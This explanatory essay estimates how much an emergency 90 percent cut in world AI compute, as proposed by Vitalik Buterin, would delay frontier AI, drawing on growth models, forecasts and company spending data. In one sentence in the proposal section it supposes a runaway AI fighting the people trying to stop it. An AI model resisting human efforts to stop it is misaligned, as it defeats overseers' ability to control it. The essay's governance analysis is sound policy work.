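# How much a one-to-two-year, 90 percent cut in AI compute would slow frontier AI

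## The proposed cut and what it would take away

Frontier models, the most capable AI systems, take enormous amounts of computing work to build and run. Specialised chips in large data centres do this work, known as compute, which is measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips of a standard type. A company without chips can neither train a model nor offer one to customers, so restricting compute is an obvious approach for anyone who wants the option of slowing AI down. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, has made one of the more drastic proposals, an emergency cut of 90 percent or more in the world's available compute for one to two years. How long this would delay AI depends on how much progress relies on compute, and on what happens after the cut ends.

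### Buterin's proposal

A year before writing *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) had argued for speeding up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software, without handing more power to central authorities. People in AI safety replied that this was fine given half a century, but that human-level AI might be three years off and superintelligence three years after that, so somebody also had to slow dangerous AI development. In *d/acc*, Buterin found this the most compelling objection to his earlier essay and discussed two responses. The milder one is legal liability for harm done with AI. He would favour the other, the cut, if he became convinced that liability was too weak.

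He wants the world to be able to make the cut, but not to use that ability until warning signs appear that near-superintelligent AI is starting to do things that risk catastrophic damage. He argues that merely having that ability would do developers little harm before then.

Makers of industrial-scale AI hardware would build a trusted chip into each unit, and the unit would keep running only if it received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not be specific to any device, so nobody could authorise one data centre without authorising all the others, or quietly exempt an army. The scheme would not cover consumer hardware. Buterin limits the cut to 90 to 99 percent because eliminating the rest would require kill switches in laptops and draconian measures against small countries.

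He prefers to target hardware because he expects a rule on hardware to stay effective longer than other rules. California's SB-1047, the main AI bill of 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. By the time he wrote, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 had reached state-of-the-art quality for about $6 million, and with OpenAI's o1, spending had begun to shift from training models to running them. He argues that quality has continued to depend heavily on available compute throughout these changes. He also argues that a runaway AI with ten to a hundred times less compute might lose a fast-moving fight against the people trying to stop it, which could be true even if the cut hardly slowed research.

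His largest claim is that a year of "wartime mode" can easily equal a hundred years of work under complacency. He offers no case or measurement to support this ratio. If it were even roughly right, the exact length of the delay would matter much less than whether governments and researchers actually adopted wartime mode.

Buterin does not think the cut solves anything by itself. He argues that a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier, so the time gained has to be used to build lasting defences against hacking, engineered plagues and mass persuasion. The lag may be shorter than five years. In a review of its 2025 findings, the research group Epoch AI expected any frontier capability to be widely available in less than a year, through open models that run on a personal computer. But developers train those small models on industrial hardware,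 and a cut would slow that work too, so the recent lag is a poor guide to the lag under a cut.

Buterin returned to the idea on X in December 2025, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centres. According to Asianet Newsable's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, Buterin replied that a "pause button" able to remove 90 to 99 percent of computing power later would be better than slowing AI now. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) said he had only medium confidence about where AI is heading, and objected to the plan that safety-minded companies should race ahead and use their lead to work on safety at the end. That objection fits his 2025 proposal, in which he wanted limits that bind everyone equally and criticised export controls for relying on trust in one side.

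### Ninety percent of what

The lock works only in hardware that contains it, so it would take years to become useful, a point Buterin does not discuss. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 put the growth of compute capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. If that growth continued and nobody retired or refitted older chips, locked hardware would make up 90 percent of the total about two and a half years after all new chips began to include the lock, and 99 percent after nearly five. Governments would therefore have to require the lock long before the emergency.

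A 90 percent cut in the world's compute could reduce a given developer's compute by more or less than 90 percent. If the three bodies stopped signing, every locked chip would stop working, and the remaining tenth would consist of laptops, old hardware and anything else out of reach. A frontier company with new chips would lose nearly all its compute. Signing one week in ten would bring its loss closer to 90 percent. A scheme that left a tenth of the industrial chips running and let companies bid for them could instead leave some developers with more than a tenth of their compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, which is at least as much as all the compute that would remain. The five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half, so much of the loss would fall on other users. The simplest case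 to analyze is one in which each developer keeps a tenth of its compute.

### What companies use compute for

AI companies use compute for the final training runs that produce the models they release. Before a final run, they experiment with trial runs at various sizes to find out which algorithms and data work, and they train models that they never release. They also run AI agents as automated researchers, which write code and carry out experiments. Finally, they run finished models to answer customers' requests.

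The final training run, the part most people have in mind, uses a small share of a company's research and development compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, with roughly 10 percent going to final runs. The same calculation gave 23 percent for MiniMax and 12 percent for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their accounts for stock-market listings in January 2026. Three companies are a small sample. The figures also measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the experiments' share of the actual operations is probably somewhat lower than their share of spending.

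Even so, these proportions suggest that the cut would be harsher than it sounds. A tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research budget would have covered only its final training runs, so the company would have had to choose between finishing models and looking for better methods.

An AI company could soften the cut's effect on its research by taking compute away from its customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running models in 2025. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a hypothetical company that devotes 64 percent of its compute to making AI more capable and 19 percent to customers. If that company gave all its remaining compute to capabilities research, compute for that research would fall by a factor of 6.4 instead of the 10 it would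 fall under an even cut, but the company would lose most of its revenue.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A 90 percent cut would leave about $5 billion, which is what the company spent on research compute in 2024. Measured by spending, the cut would set a leading developer back about two years, though the developer would keep everything it has learned since.

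### Effective compute, and why the models survive

Software efficiency is how much capability each unit of training compute yields, and it reflects what a developer has learned. Its growth is called algorithmic progress. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the software efficiency at the time, and forecasters use it as a rough measure of a model's capability.

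Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations. If we set software efficiency that year to 1, the model has 10^26 units of effective compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, so a year later the same number of operations would yield 3.5 × 10^26 units. With a tenth of the operations, the company would get 3.5 × 10^25 units, about a third of the old model's effective compute. If software kept improving at that pace, a new model on the reduced budget would match the old one in a little under two years. But software improves largely through experiments, and the cut would also remove 90 percent of the compute for those. Estimates of the slowdown therefore depend mainly on how much the cut would slow algorithmic progress.

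The example has the company train a new model from nothing, which it often need not do. Compute is a flow, the work that chips do per month. Trained models are a stock. The cut reduces the flow to a tenth and leaves the stock alone: the company keeps its best model and can go on training it. In symbols, if T is the training compute spent each month and S is software efficiency, effective compute E grows each month by

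T × S.

The cut divides T by ten, so E keeps growing, but more slowly. A model that starts at 100 units and gains 10 a month would reach 220 after a year. Under the cut, with software unchanged, it would gain 1 a month and reach 112.

The cut would leave past training intact, so subtracting nine tenths of the existing model's effective compute would overstate the slowdown. Multiplying all past training by each new gain in software efficiency would understate it, because a better algorithm raises the value only of operations still to come, and the company would have only a tenth as many of those. Some improvements, such as a new architecture, may also require the company to restart training from zero, which is when the cut would slow it most.

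Running a model also needs a continuous supply of compute. A company that had ten thousand copies of an agent working on research could run only about a thousand at once after an even cut, though each would be as capable as before.

### Cut, freeze and ban

A freeze on growth lets existing chips run but stops new ones from being added. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill close to this in March 2026. It would pause new data centres in the United States until national safeguards were in place (Daly, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction*) and bar exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without such safeguards (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

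Capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, so a one-year freeze leaves developers with 2.6 times less compute than they would have had, and a two-year freeze with almost seven times less. A cut that holds compute at a tenth of its starting level also stops this growth, so the shortfall against unhindered growth is 26-fold after one year and about 68-fold after two. Estimates of the slowdown will therefore be smaller if they compare the cut with frozen compute rather than with growing compute.

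A ban on training would leave the chips running but forbid one use of them. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) describes a version for a single company, which would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research, and move the staff to products and to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. If the ban covered only frontier training runs, the company could still use all its chips to search for better algorithms, whereas the proposed cut would let it train anything it liked but with only a tenth of its chips. Larsen and Dean propose something in between, a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the point at which AI begins to improve itself rapidly by a year.

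A ban on AI training might in practice become a cut in compute. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, concludes from a reading of the field that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the tools for checking what the chips are doing are not ready. Inspectors and satellites would have to verify compliance instead.

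### From slowdown to delay

The slowdown factor, N, is how many times longer it takes to get from one level of capability to the next under the cut than without it. The delay is how much later a given capability arrives. In a cut lasting D years, developers get only as far as they would otherwise have got in D/N years. On the day the cut ends they are behind by

D − D/N = D(1 − 1/N).

| Slowdown factor N | Delay after a one-year cut | Delay after a two-year cut |
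|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 6 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 10 | about 11 months | about 22 months |
| Complete halt | 12 months | 24 months |

The delay can never exceed the length of the cut, and it grows fastest when the slowdown factor is small. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 3 doubles the delay. One growth model gives a factor of about 6 for a tenfold reduction in compute, and going from there to a complete halt adds only four months of delay over a two-year cut. Whether the true factor is 1.5 or 3 therefore matters much more than whether it is 6 or 10.

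By the same arithmetic, with N = 6, developers would make only four months of ordinary progress during a two-year cut. A dangerous capability that was three months away when the cut began would still arrive during it, after eighteen months. One that was five months away would not arrive before compute was restored, but it might then come quickly, because developers may for a while progress faster than they did before the cut. The table shows the delay at the end of the cut, which may not last.

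## Growth models: how far a tenfold cut slows progress

The quickest way to convert a cut in compute into time is to calculate how long ago the developer had the amount that remains. A tenfold cut takes a developer back 2.1 years if its compute has been growing threefold a year, and 1.4 years if it has been growing fivefold. Both rates are realistic, because experiment compute at the leading companies grows about threefold a year, and in 2024 Epoch AI put growth in the training compute of frontier models at four- to fivefold. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives 2.6-fold growth in total compute capacity over a year, and at that rate a tenfold cut takes a developer back 2.4 years.

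Oddly, rewinding makes a cut seem to set the industry back further when it is adding chips more slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow, because large projects take longer to complete and investors prefer to commit money in stages. If growth slowed to twofold a year, the same cut would rewind 3.3 years.

Rewinding finds the date when a developer last had as much compute as the cut would leave it, but ignores the models it keeps, so a one-year cut can appear to set it back 2.1 years. Rewinding also assumes that progress resumes at its usual pace from that earlier point. But compute would stay at a tenth throughout the cut, and researchers would have fewer experiments to learn from. A better estimate has to track trained models, training and software separately.

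### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI comes to automate AI research. In the first stage, AI takes over coding, until an AI called the Automated Coder can replace a company's whole coding staff. In the second, AI acquires research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, until a "Superhuman AI Researcher" makes human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself, possibly as far as superintelligence. The same formulas apply in all three stages. Experiment compute and labour, whether human or AI, combine into research effort, which raises software efficiency. Extra coding ability helps less and less as a project runs short of compute for experiments.

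The model's builders say they have data for only some of its parameters and filled in the rest with intuitive guesses. One of them doesn't much trust the dates it predicts, and trusts its predictions about the speed of progress after automation even less, but knows of no single method that deserves more trust.

A 2026 estimate used a modified version of this model to simulate a tenfold cut in compute. Its median slowdown factor was about 6, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. These figures compare a developer whose compute and labour stay constant after it reaches some milestone with one whose compute falls to a tenth at that milestone and stays there. The estimate assumes the company cuts compute for experiments, AI agents and final training in equal proportion.

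### From a tenfold cut to a sixfold slowdown

Effective compute E grows at a rate of T × S, the flow of training compute times software efficiency. Its growth relative to its current level, which serves as the rate of AI progress, is therefore

g = T × S / E.

On the day of the cut T falls tenfold while S and E stay where they were, so g falls tenfold too. That is the worst moment for the developer. Software goes on improving, if more slowly, and each operation spent on training becomes worth more than the last. The calculus for this is short. Write h for the growth rate of T × S, and then

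dg/dt = g × (h − g).

With T fixed after the cut, h is the growth rate of software. While g is below h, the bracket is positive and progress speeds up again. Progress settles into a steady rate when g equals h, with capability growing as fast as software.

How far progress recovers thus depends on what the cut does to software. The model uses a standard law from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of S = R / S^b.

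Here R is research effort and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. They never get harder if b is 0, while if b is 1, a doubling of software efficiency doubles the effort needed for the next one percent improvement. The cut divides R by a factor v. The AI Futures Model puts v at about 2.5 for a tenfold loss of experiment compute, based on interviews with AI researchers and a survey of them.

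Now compare two developers at the same level of capability, one with all its compute and one with a tenth, once each has settled into steady growth. For both of them E = T × S / g. The second has a tenth of the training flow and grows N times more slowly, so to have the same E it must have 10/N times as much software as the first. It has in effect made up for missing chips with better algorithms. But those were the easier algorithms to find, and its next improvement is harder by a factor of (10/N)^b. Its software therefore grows more slowly on two counts:

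N = v × (10/N)^b.

Solving for N gives the long-run slowdown:

N = (v × 10^b)^(1/(1+b)).

With v = 2.5 and b = 1, N is the square root of 25, or 5. At equal capability, the developer under the cut has twice as much software, which makes new ideas twice as hard to find, and 2.5 times less research effort, so the combined factor is 2 × 2.5 = 5. With b = 1.7, the formula gives 6, which is also the median of the simulations.

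The results at extreme values of b also make sense. As b approaches 0, the slowdown shrinks to v, because only the loss of research effort slows software growth, and capability eventually keeps pace with software. When b is very large, software hardly improves regardless of research effort, so all progress has to come from training and the slowdown is the full factor of ten.

| How fast ideas get harder (b) | Effort falls 1.5-fold | Effort falls 2.5-fold | Effort falls 5-fold |
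|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 1.7 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 8.4 |

The simulations mostly agree with the formula. With the parameters at their median values, N stays between 5.2 and about 6 however capable AI is when the cut comes. When the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, the median N across simulations drops to about 5. At that stage human researchers still do more of the work, and the assumption of a constant elasticity between compute and research effort is less reliable over a tenfold range.

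The same algebra covers cuts of other sizes. If a tenfold cut reduces research effort from 1 to 1/2.5, the elasticity is 0.4, and a k-fold cut slows progress by a factor of k^((0.4 + b)/(1 + b)). If Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company took all the compute it could from its customers, its research compute would fall by a factor of only 6.4, and its slowdown would be about 4 instead of 5 or 6. A 99 percent cut, at the other end of Buterin's range, would give a slowdown of 25 to 36. Nobody has good evidence on research at a hundredth of today's compute, but once the slowdown exceeds a factor of 6, its exact value hardly changes the delay.

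### Why other models give a factor of about two

Older models treat compute differently, and the same inputs imply a much smaller slowdown in them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reviews two of these models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. Both multiply software efficiency (S) by training compute to get effective compute (E). In such a model, E = C × S, where C is all the training compute used so far.

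A cut only stops C from growing much. If compute and software had each supplied half of the growth in E, the software half would continue and progress would slow by a factor of two. The slowdown would be smaller if software had supplied more than half. If the cut also damages research, software growth falls by a factor of 2.5. Progress is then 2.5 times slower than with frozen compute, which is still less than half of 6.

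These models understate the slowdown because every rise in S increases the value they assign to past training as well as new training. This matters little while compute is growing fast, because most training is then recent, but it matters a great deal when compute is cut suddenly.

Applying the cut to C itself errs the other way, because effective compute would immediately drop tenfold. With software improving 2.5-fold a year, developers would need two and a half years to recover the loss, so they would end a two-year cut with worse models than they had at the start.

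The approach built on T × S is the most sensible of the three, but it treats all training as a single run that never ends. This leaves out restarts from zero, so the true slowdown is probably somewhat larger than this approach predicts. Better tools and better ways of running a model also improve models that already exist, and to that extent the older approach is right. We would need experiments to find out how much software progress is of that kind.

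### How firm the factor of six is

A median of 6 doesn't determine either the loss of research effort or b, because a fivefold loss with b at 0.36 gives the same answer as a 2.5-fold loss with b at 1.7. Uncertainty about how fast software is improving now contributes most to the width of the 80 percent interval, followed by uncertainty about the elasticity of research to compute.

The estimated slowdown depends heavily on how fast software is improving now. Under the law for software, steady growth requires research effort to grow just fast enough to offset rising difficulty. The faster software has improved for a given growth in effort, the smaller b must be, and the smaller the slowdown. In the AI Futures Model, threefold annual growth in experiment compute multiplies research effort by about 1.55 a year, and a doubling of human labour multiplies it by perhaps another 1.2, for a combined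 factor of about 1.8. If that has sustained software growth of 3.5-fold a year, b is about 0.5 and a tenfold compute cut gives N of about 4. If it has sustained tenfold growth, b is about 0.26 and N is 3.3, just below the published interval.

This check also has weak points. It assumes steady growth and leaves out the work of AI agents, which adds to research effort and so raises the b that fits the record. A shortage of experiment compute during an intelligence explosion, when AI improves itself at an increasing rate, could also push v well above 2.5. Still, the check is a reason to take the lower half of the interval seriously, at least for a cut that comes before AI does most of the research.

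### The first two years

N is a long-run figure, but the proposed cut would last one or two years. The developer starts that period ten times slower and recovers only gradually, so N overstates its progress during the cut. We can use the equations to calculate by how much.

Suppose software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, compute is otherwise constant, and the cut lowers research effort 2.5-fold. To keep things simple, let software grow at its reduced rate throughout. Because software has been improving so fast, nine tenths of the best model's effective compute comes from the past year's training, which is why losing the training flow hurts so much. After t years of the cut, effective compute has grown by a factor of

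1 + (v/10) × (e^(r × t/v) − 1),

where r is 2.3, the continuous rate equivalent to tenfold growth a year. After one year the result is 1.38, where uninterrupted progress would have given 10. After two years it is 2.33 instead of 100.

The first year of the cut yields 0.14 years of normal progress, or less than two months. Two years yield 0.37 years in total, or between four and five months, so the delay at the end of a two-year cut would be about nineteen and a half months. Progress partly recovers during the cut, from ten times slower than normal on the first day to five and a half times slower after a year and less than four times slower after two. These figures illustrate the equations and are not a published forecast.

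Other values of v change the picture less than one might expect, with one exception.

| Fall in research effort (v) | Normal progress in a one-year cut | Normal progress in a two-year cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 years | 1.04 years |
| 2.5-fold | 0.14 years | 0.37 years |
| 5-fold | 0.11 years | 0.24 years |
| 10-fold | 0.10 years | 0.20 years |

The top row assumes that research continues exactly as before, producing new algorithms at the same rate. A one-year cut would still delay AI by almost nine months, because developers would not have enough compute to take full advantage of the new algorithms in training. In the second year, algorithmic progress would make up for the missing chips, and the delay would stay at about a year however long the cut lasted. The second year adds much to the delay only if the compute shortage also slows research, so v is the quantity to look at in company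 data and surveys.

The example leaves out the rising difficulty of ideas. If b = 1 and research effort rises with capability, so that an unhindered developer's software still grows tenfold a year, including this difficulty lowers the yield to 0.13 years of progress after one year and 0.30 after two. Slower software growth has a similar effect, with yields of 0.12 and 0.29 at 3.5-fold a year in the simple version. If compute would have grown 2.6-fold a year without the cut, instead of staying constant, the yields are 0.13 and 0.32. Uncertainty about b and the baseline therefore matters much less over one or two years than it does for the long-run factor, and shifts the delay at the end of a two-year cut by about a month.

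The result changes more with the speed of research when the cut begins. Suppose software was improving a hundredfold a year, twice as fast in these terms. A two-year cut would then allow half a year of progress at that pace, equal to a full year at the old pace. Faster algorithmic progress makes up for missing chips sooner, so delaying the cut until there are alarming signs of self-improvement would allow more progress.

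### Freezing compute instead of cutting it

Runs of the AI Futures Model that freeze compute instead of cutting it show how much timing matters. In these runs, training and experiment compute permanently stop growing at a chosen date. With one team member's parameters and no freeze, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence follows 1.33 years later. A freeze from the start of 2027 delays the Automated Coder to 2039, twelve years after the freeze begins instead of three, which is a fourfold slowdown. Superintelligence then takes well over five more years.

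The same freeze slows progress far less if it starts in 2029. The Automated Coder arrives in March 2031, after about 2.2 years instead of 1.2, so the slowdown is less than twofold. The freeze still lengthens the step to superintelligence to four years, about three times its normal length. The model leaves out AI's help in designing new chips, so it probably understates what the freeze would prevent at that stage.

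The fourfold figure can be roughly reconstructed as follows. Growth in experiment compute accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in research effort, and human labour for the rest. Without compute growth, research effort grows at 30 percent of its former rate. Software progress slows only gradually, because researchers have as many chips on the first day of a freeze as they had the day before. Over a dozen years, software growth averages perhaps half of what it would have been. If software and compute had each supplied half of all progress, losing compute's half and half of software's leaves a quarter of the total.

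The freeze is mild at first and gets worse over time, while the cut is most severe on the first day. The nine-year delay in the 2027 run is evidence about a permanent freeze, so applying it to a cut that ends after two years would be a mistake.

The default dates in these runs are also out of date. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone, to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). A freeze starting in 2027 would then be closer to the older run in which the freeze started in 2029, when the Automated Coder was about a year away, than to the run that produced the nine-year delay.

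### The time-horizon model

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, uses a simpler method to forecast how slower compute growth would affect AI's time horizon. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, defines the time horizon as the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months.

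The three researchers assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute. They model software with the same law as the cut model, with experiment compute as the only input. In the long run, the growth rate of software is then proportional to that of experiment compute, and the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of all research compute. If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon.

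OpenAI's own projections of its spending to 2030 imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. With those projections as input, the model predicts that AI will complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend predicts. At 80 percent reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress needed to reach them falls in the period of slow growth.

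The researchers tested whether the time horizon follows compute in this way by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms and differ only in training compute. On logarithmic scales, the relationship was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. When the researchers allowed for diminishing returns, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. Two families are thin evidence for a forecast that reaches into the 2030s, and the researchers call their results consistent with the theory but not decisive.

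On that line, the time horizon grows about 2.8-fold for each tenfold increase in effective compute. In the worked example above, if models could handle eight-hour tasks at the start of the cut, they would handle tasks of about twelve hours two years later, compared with about 65 hours without the cut.

The forecast doesn't carry over to a cut, because the proportional rule describes growth after software has adjusted and works well only while compute changes smoothly. The rule predicts that the time horizon would stop growing if compute stopped growing, and that AI would get worse if compute fell tenfold, but neither would happen within two years. The underlying law predicts a milder slowdown. With b = 1 and software starting at 3.5-fold growth a year, software would still improve 3.5-fold during a complete two-year freeze in compute, compared with about 12-fold without the freeze.

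When the researchers also let human labour contribute to research, halving compute growth alone lowered growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. Their values for labour and the returns to research, combined with the elasticity of 0.4, imply that b is about 1.3 and that the slowdown from a tenfold cut is between 5 and 6. This is closer to the published median than the result of the rough check on growth rates. The disagreement is about how much research effort has grown.

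Time horizons are an unreliable measure at the top of the range. The AI Futures Model originally used them to set the effective compute that the Automated Coder requires. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called this method serviceable but full of weaknesses, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

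### When AI does the research

The time-horizon model leaves out labour, so it rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms fast enough for progress to accelerate without any more chips. Its builders acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before such an explosion begins. By late 2026 the assumption looked less safe. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 percent of the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI and not to more compute.

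A law in which compute is the only input can't represent such an effect. But an acceleration caused by AI labour doesn't prove that an explosion would sustain itself at constant compute, since each round of improvements could still be harder than the last. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the number of agents each unit of compute could support rose about 1.8-fold. Even if a company could repeat that gain every year on chips it already owned, it would need about four years after a tenfold cut to run as many agents as before.

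The acceleration was also unexpected under the AI Futures Model. Lifland and colleagues translated METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, and less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their model had given that less than a 4 percent chance for November. They could not say with confidence what had gone wrong. The sixfold slowdown estimate comes from a model of the same design, so it is tentative, particularly for a cut during an intelligence explosion.

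A constant slowdown factor adds the most time to the stages that would otherwise take longest. A sixfold slowdown, for example, adds five years to a stage that would have taken one year, but only five months to a stage that would have taken one month. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* looked at a rule that would leave companies about 5 percent of their compute for capabilities research from the Automated Coder onwards. It found that most of the extra time came at relatively low capability levels, because unhindered progress would take longest there. The group would prefer the extra time later, when the risks are greater and smarter AI can help with alignment.

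elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would for that reason combine limits on research compute with a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research. They expect the compute limit to slow progress immediately and the rule on models to bring more of its benefits in the long term.

A cut with a fixed end date might cover only part of the period of concern. With the parameters used in the freeze runs, going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence takes sixteen months. If progress were six times slower, it would take eight years, and a two-year cut would cover a quarter of that time.

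## Company data and surveys: how research speed depends on compute

No AI company has published an experiment that measures how much a tenfold cut in experiment compute would slow algorithmic research. Estimates such as the AI Futures Model's factor of 2.5 come from asking researchers what they expect, or from what companies have spent on researchers and chips.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine to produce something. In AI research the inputs are labour (L) and experiment compute (K), and the product is research effort (R). The simplest function of this sort is Cobb-Douglas:

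R = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

METR (2026) used this formula to work out how much a researcher's overall work speeds up when coding gets faster, and notes that the AI Futures Project makes a similar assumption about labour and compute. The exponent γ is the elasticity of research effort to compute. If γ is 0.4, losing 1 percent of compute reduces research effort by about 0.4 percent, however much compute remains. A tenfold cut then lowers research effort to 10^−0.4, or 40 percent of its former level, which is the AI Futures Model's 2.5-fold slowdown. To offset the cut by hiring, a company would need 4.6 times as many researchers.

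The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function adds a number, σ, for how easily one input can replace the other:

R = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so researchers short of chips can design experiments more carefully or run them at a smaller scale, and lose little. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra thought helps little without chips to test the ideas. If σ is exactly 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas.

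For example, suppose K and L are both 1 before the cut, γ is 0.4 and σ is 0.5 (so ρ is −1). With a tenth of the compute and the same staff, research effort falls to 1/(0.4 × 10 + 0.6), or about 0.22, a 4.6-fold slowdown. Hiring would hardly help, because even unlimited researchers could not raise effort above a quarter of its former level.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Effort lost in a 10 percent cut | Effort lost in a 50 percent cut | Effort lost in a 90 percent cut |
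|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (strong substitutes) | 4 percent | 22 percent | 44 percent (1.8-fold slowdown) |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4 percent | 24 percent | 60 percent (2.5-fold) |
| 0.5 (complements) | 4 percent | 29 percent | 78 percent (4.6-fold) |
| 0.1 (nearly perfect complements) | 5 percent | 45 percent | 89 percent (9-fold) |

All four rows use a γ of 0.4, and a 10 percent compute cut slows research by almost the same amount in each. A company that lost 10 percent of its chips would therefore learn almost nothing about the effect of losing 90 percent.

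### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the researchers and compute that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. They assume that each company buys the cheapest mix of the two for the amount of research it wants. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so changes in the mix should show how readily the companies substitute one for the other. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company with a σ of 1 buys ten times as much compute per researcher, while a company with a σ near zero buys almost no more than before.

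In the data, compute per employee grew much faster than the relative price of compute fell, and the baseline estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, the same tenfold fall in price would lead a company to buy about 380 times as much compute per researcher.

Whitfill and Wu then measured research compute in near-frontier experiments, because a convincing test of a new algorithm may have to grow as frontier models do. They define the number of these experiments as research compute divided by the compute used for training. Operations had become cheaper, but training runs had grown so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to these experiments, as we would expect if labour could not replace them. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is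 statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour and near-frontier experiments appear to be almost perfect complements.

The same purchase data support opposite conclusions because the price of a computing operation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Which conclusion is right depends on whether researchers need to test algorithms at the scale of the largest models.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. The regressions use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would not be affected. If it varied, both could be wrong, especially the second, because fixing the ratio also fixes the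 number of near-frontier experiments. The headcounts also include product staff as well as researchers, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

The baseline estimate also depends heavily on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu changed their method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, and a value below 1 indicates complements. The estimate for near-frontier experiments stayed far below 1 in all their checks, though the fixed ratio may explain part of that stability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

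The baseline estimate implies that a 90 percent cut would slow research about 1.8-fold. The second estimate implies a nine- or tenfold slowdown, but only if researchers still have to show that new algorithms work at the scale of the models that existed before the cut. If the company also made its final training runs ten times smaller, it could run as many experiments per final run as before, and the formula would predict no slowdown in research. Laboratory tests of particular algorithms are better evidence than company accounts on whether new algorithms have to be tested at the earlier scale.

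The disagreement over how much research would slow affects the delay more if better software also improves existing models. In the simplified calculation for a two-year cut, where new algorithms make only future training more effective, a 1.8-fold slowdown in research gives a delay of 18 months and a ninefold slowdown gives about 21.5 months. If new algorithms also fully upgraded existing models, the delays relative to frozen compute would be about 11 and 21 months.

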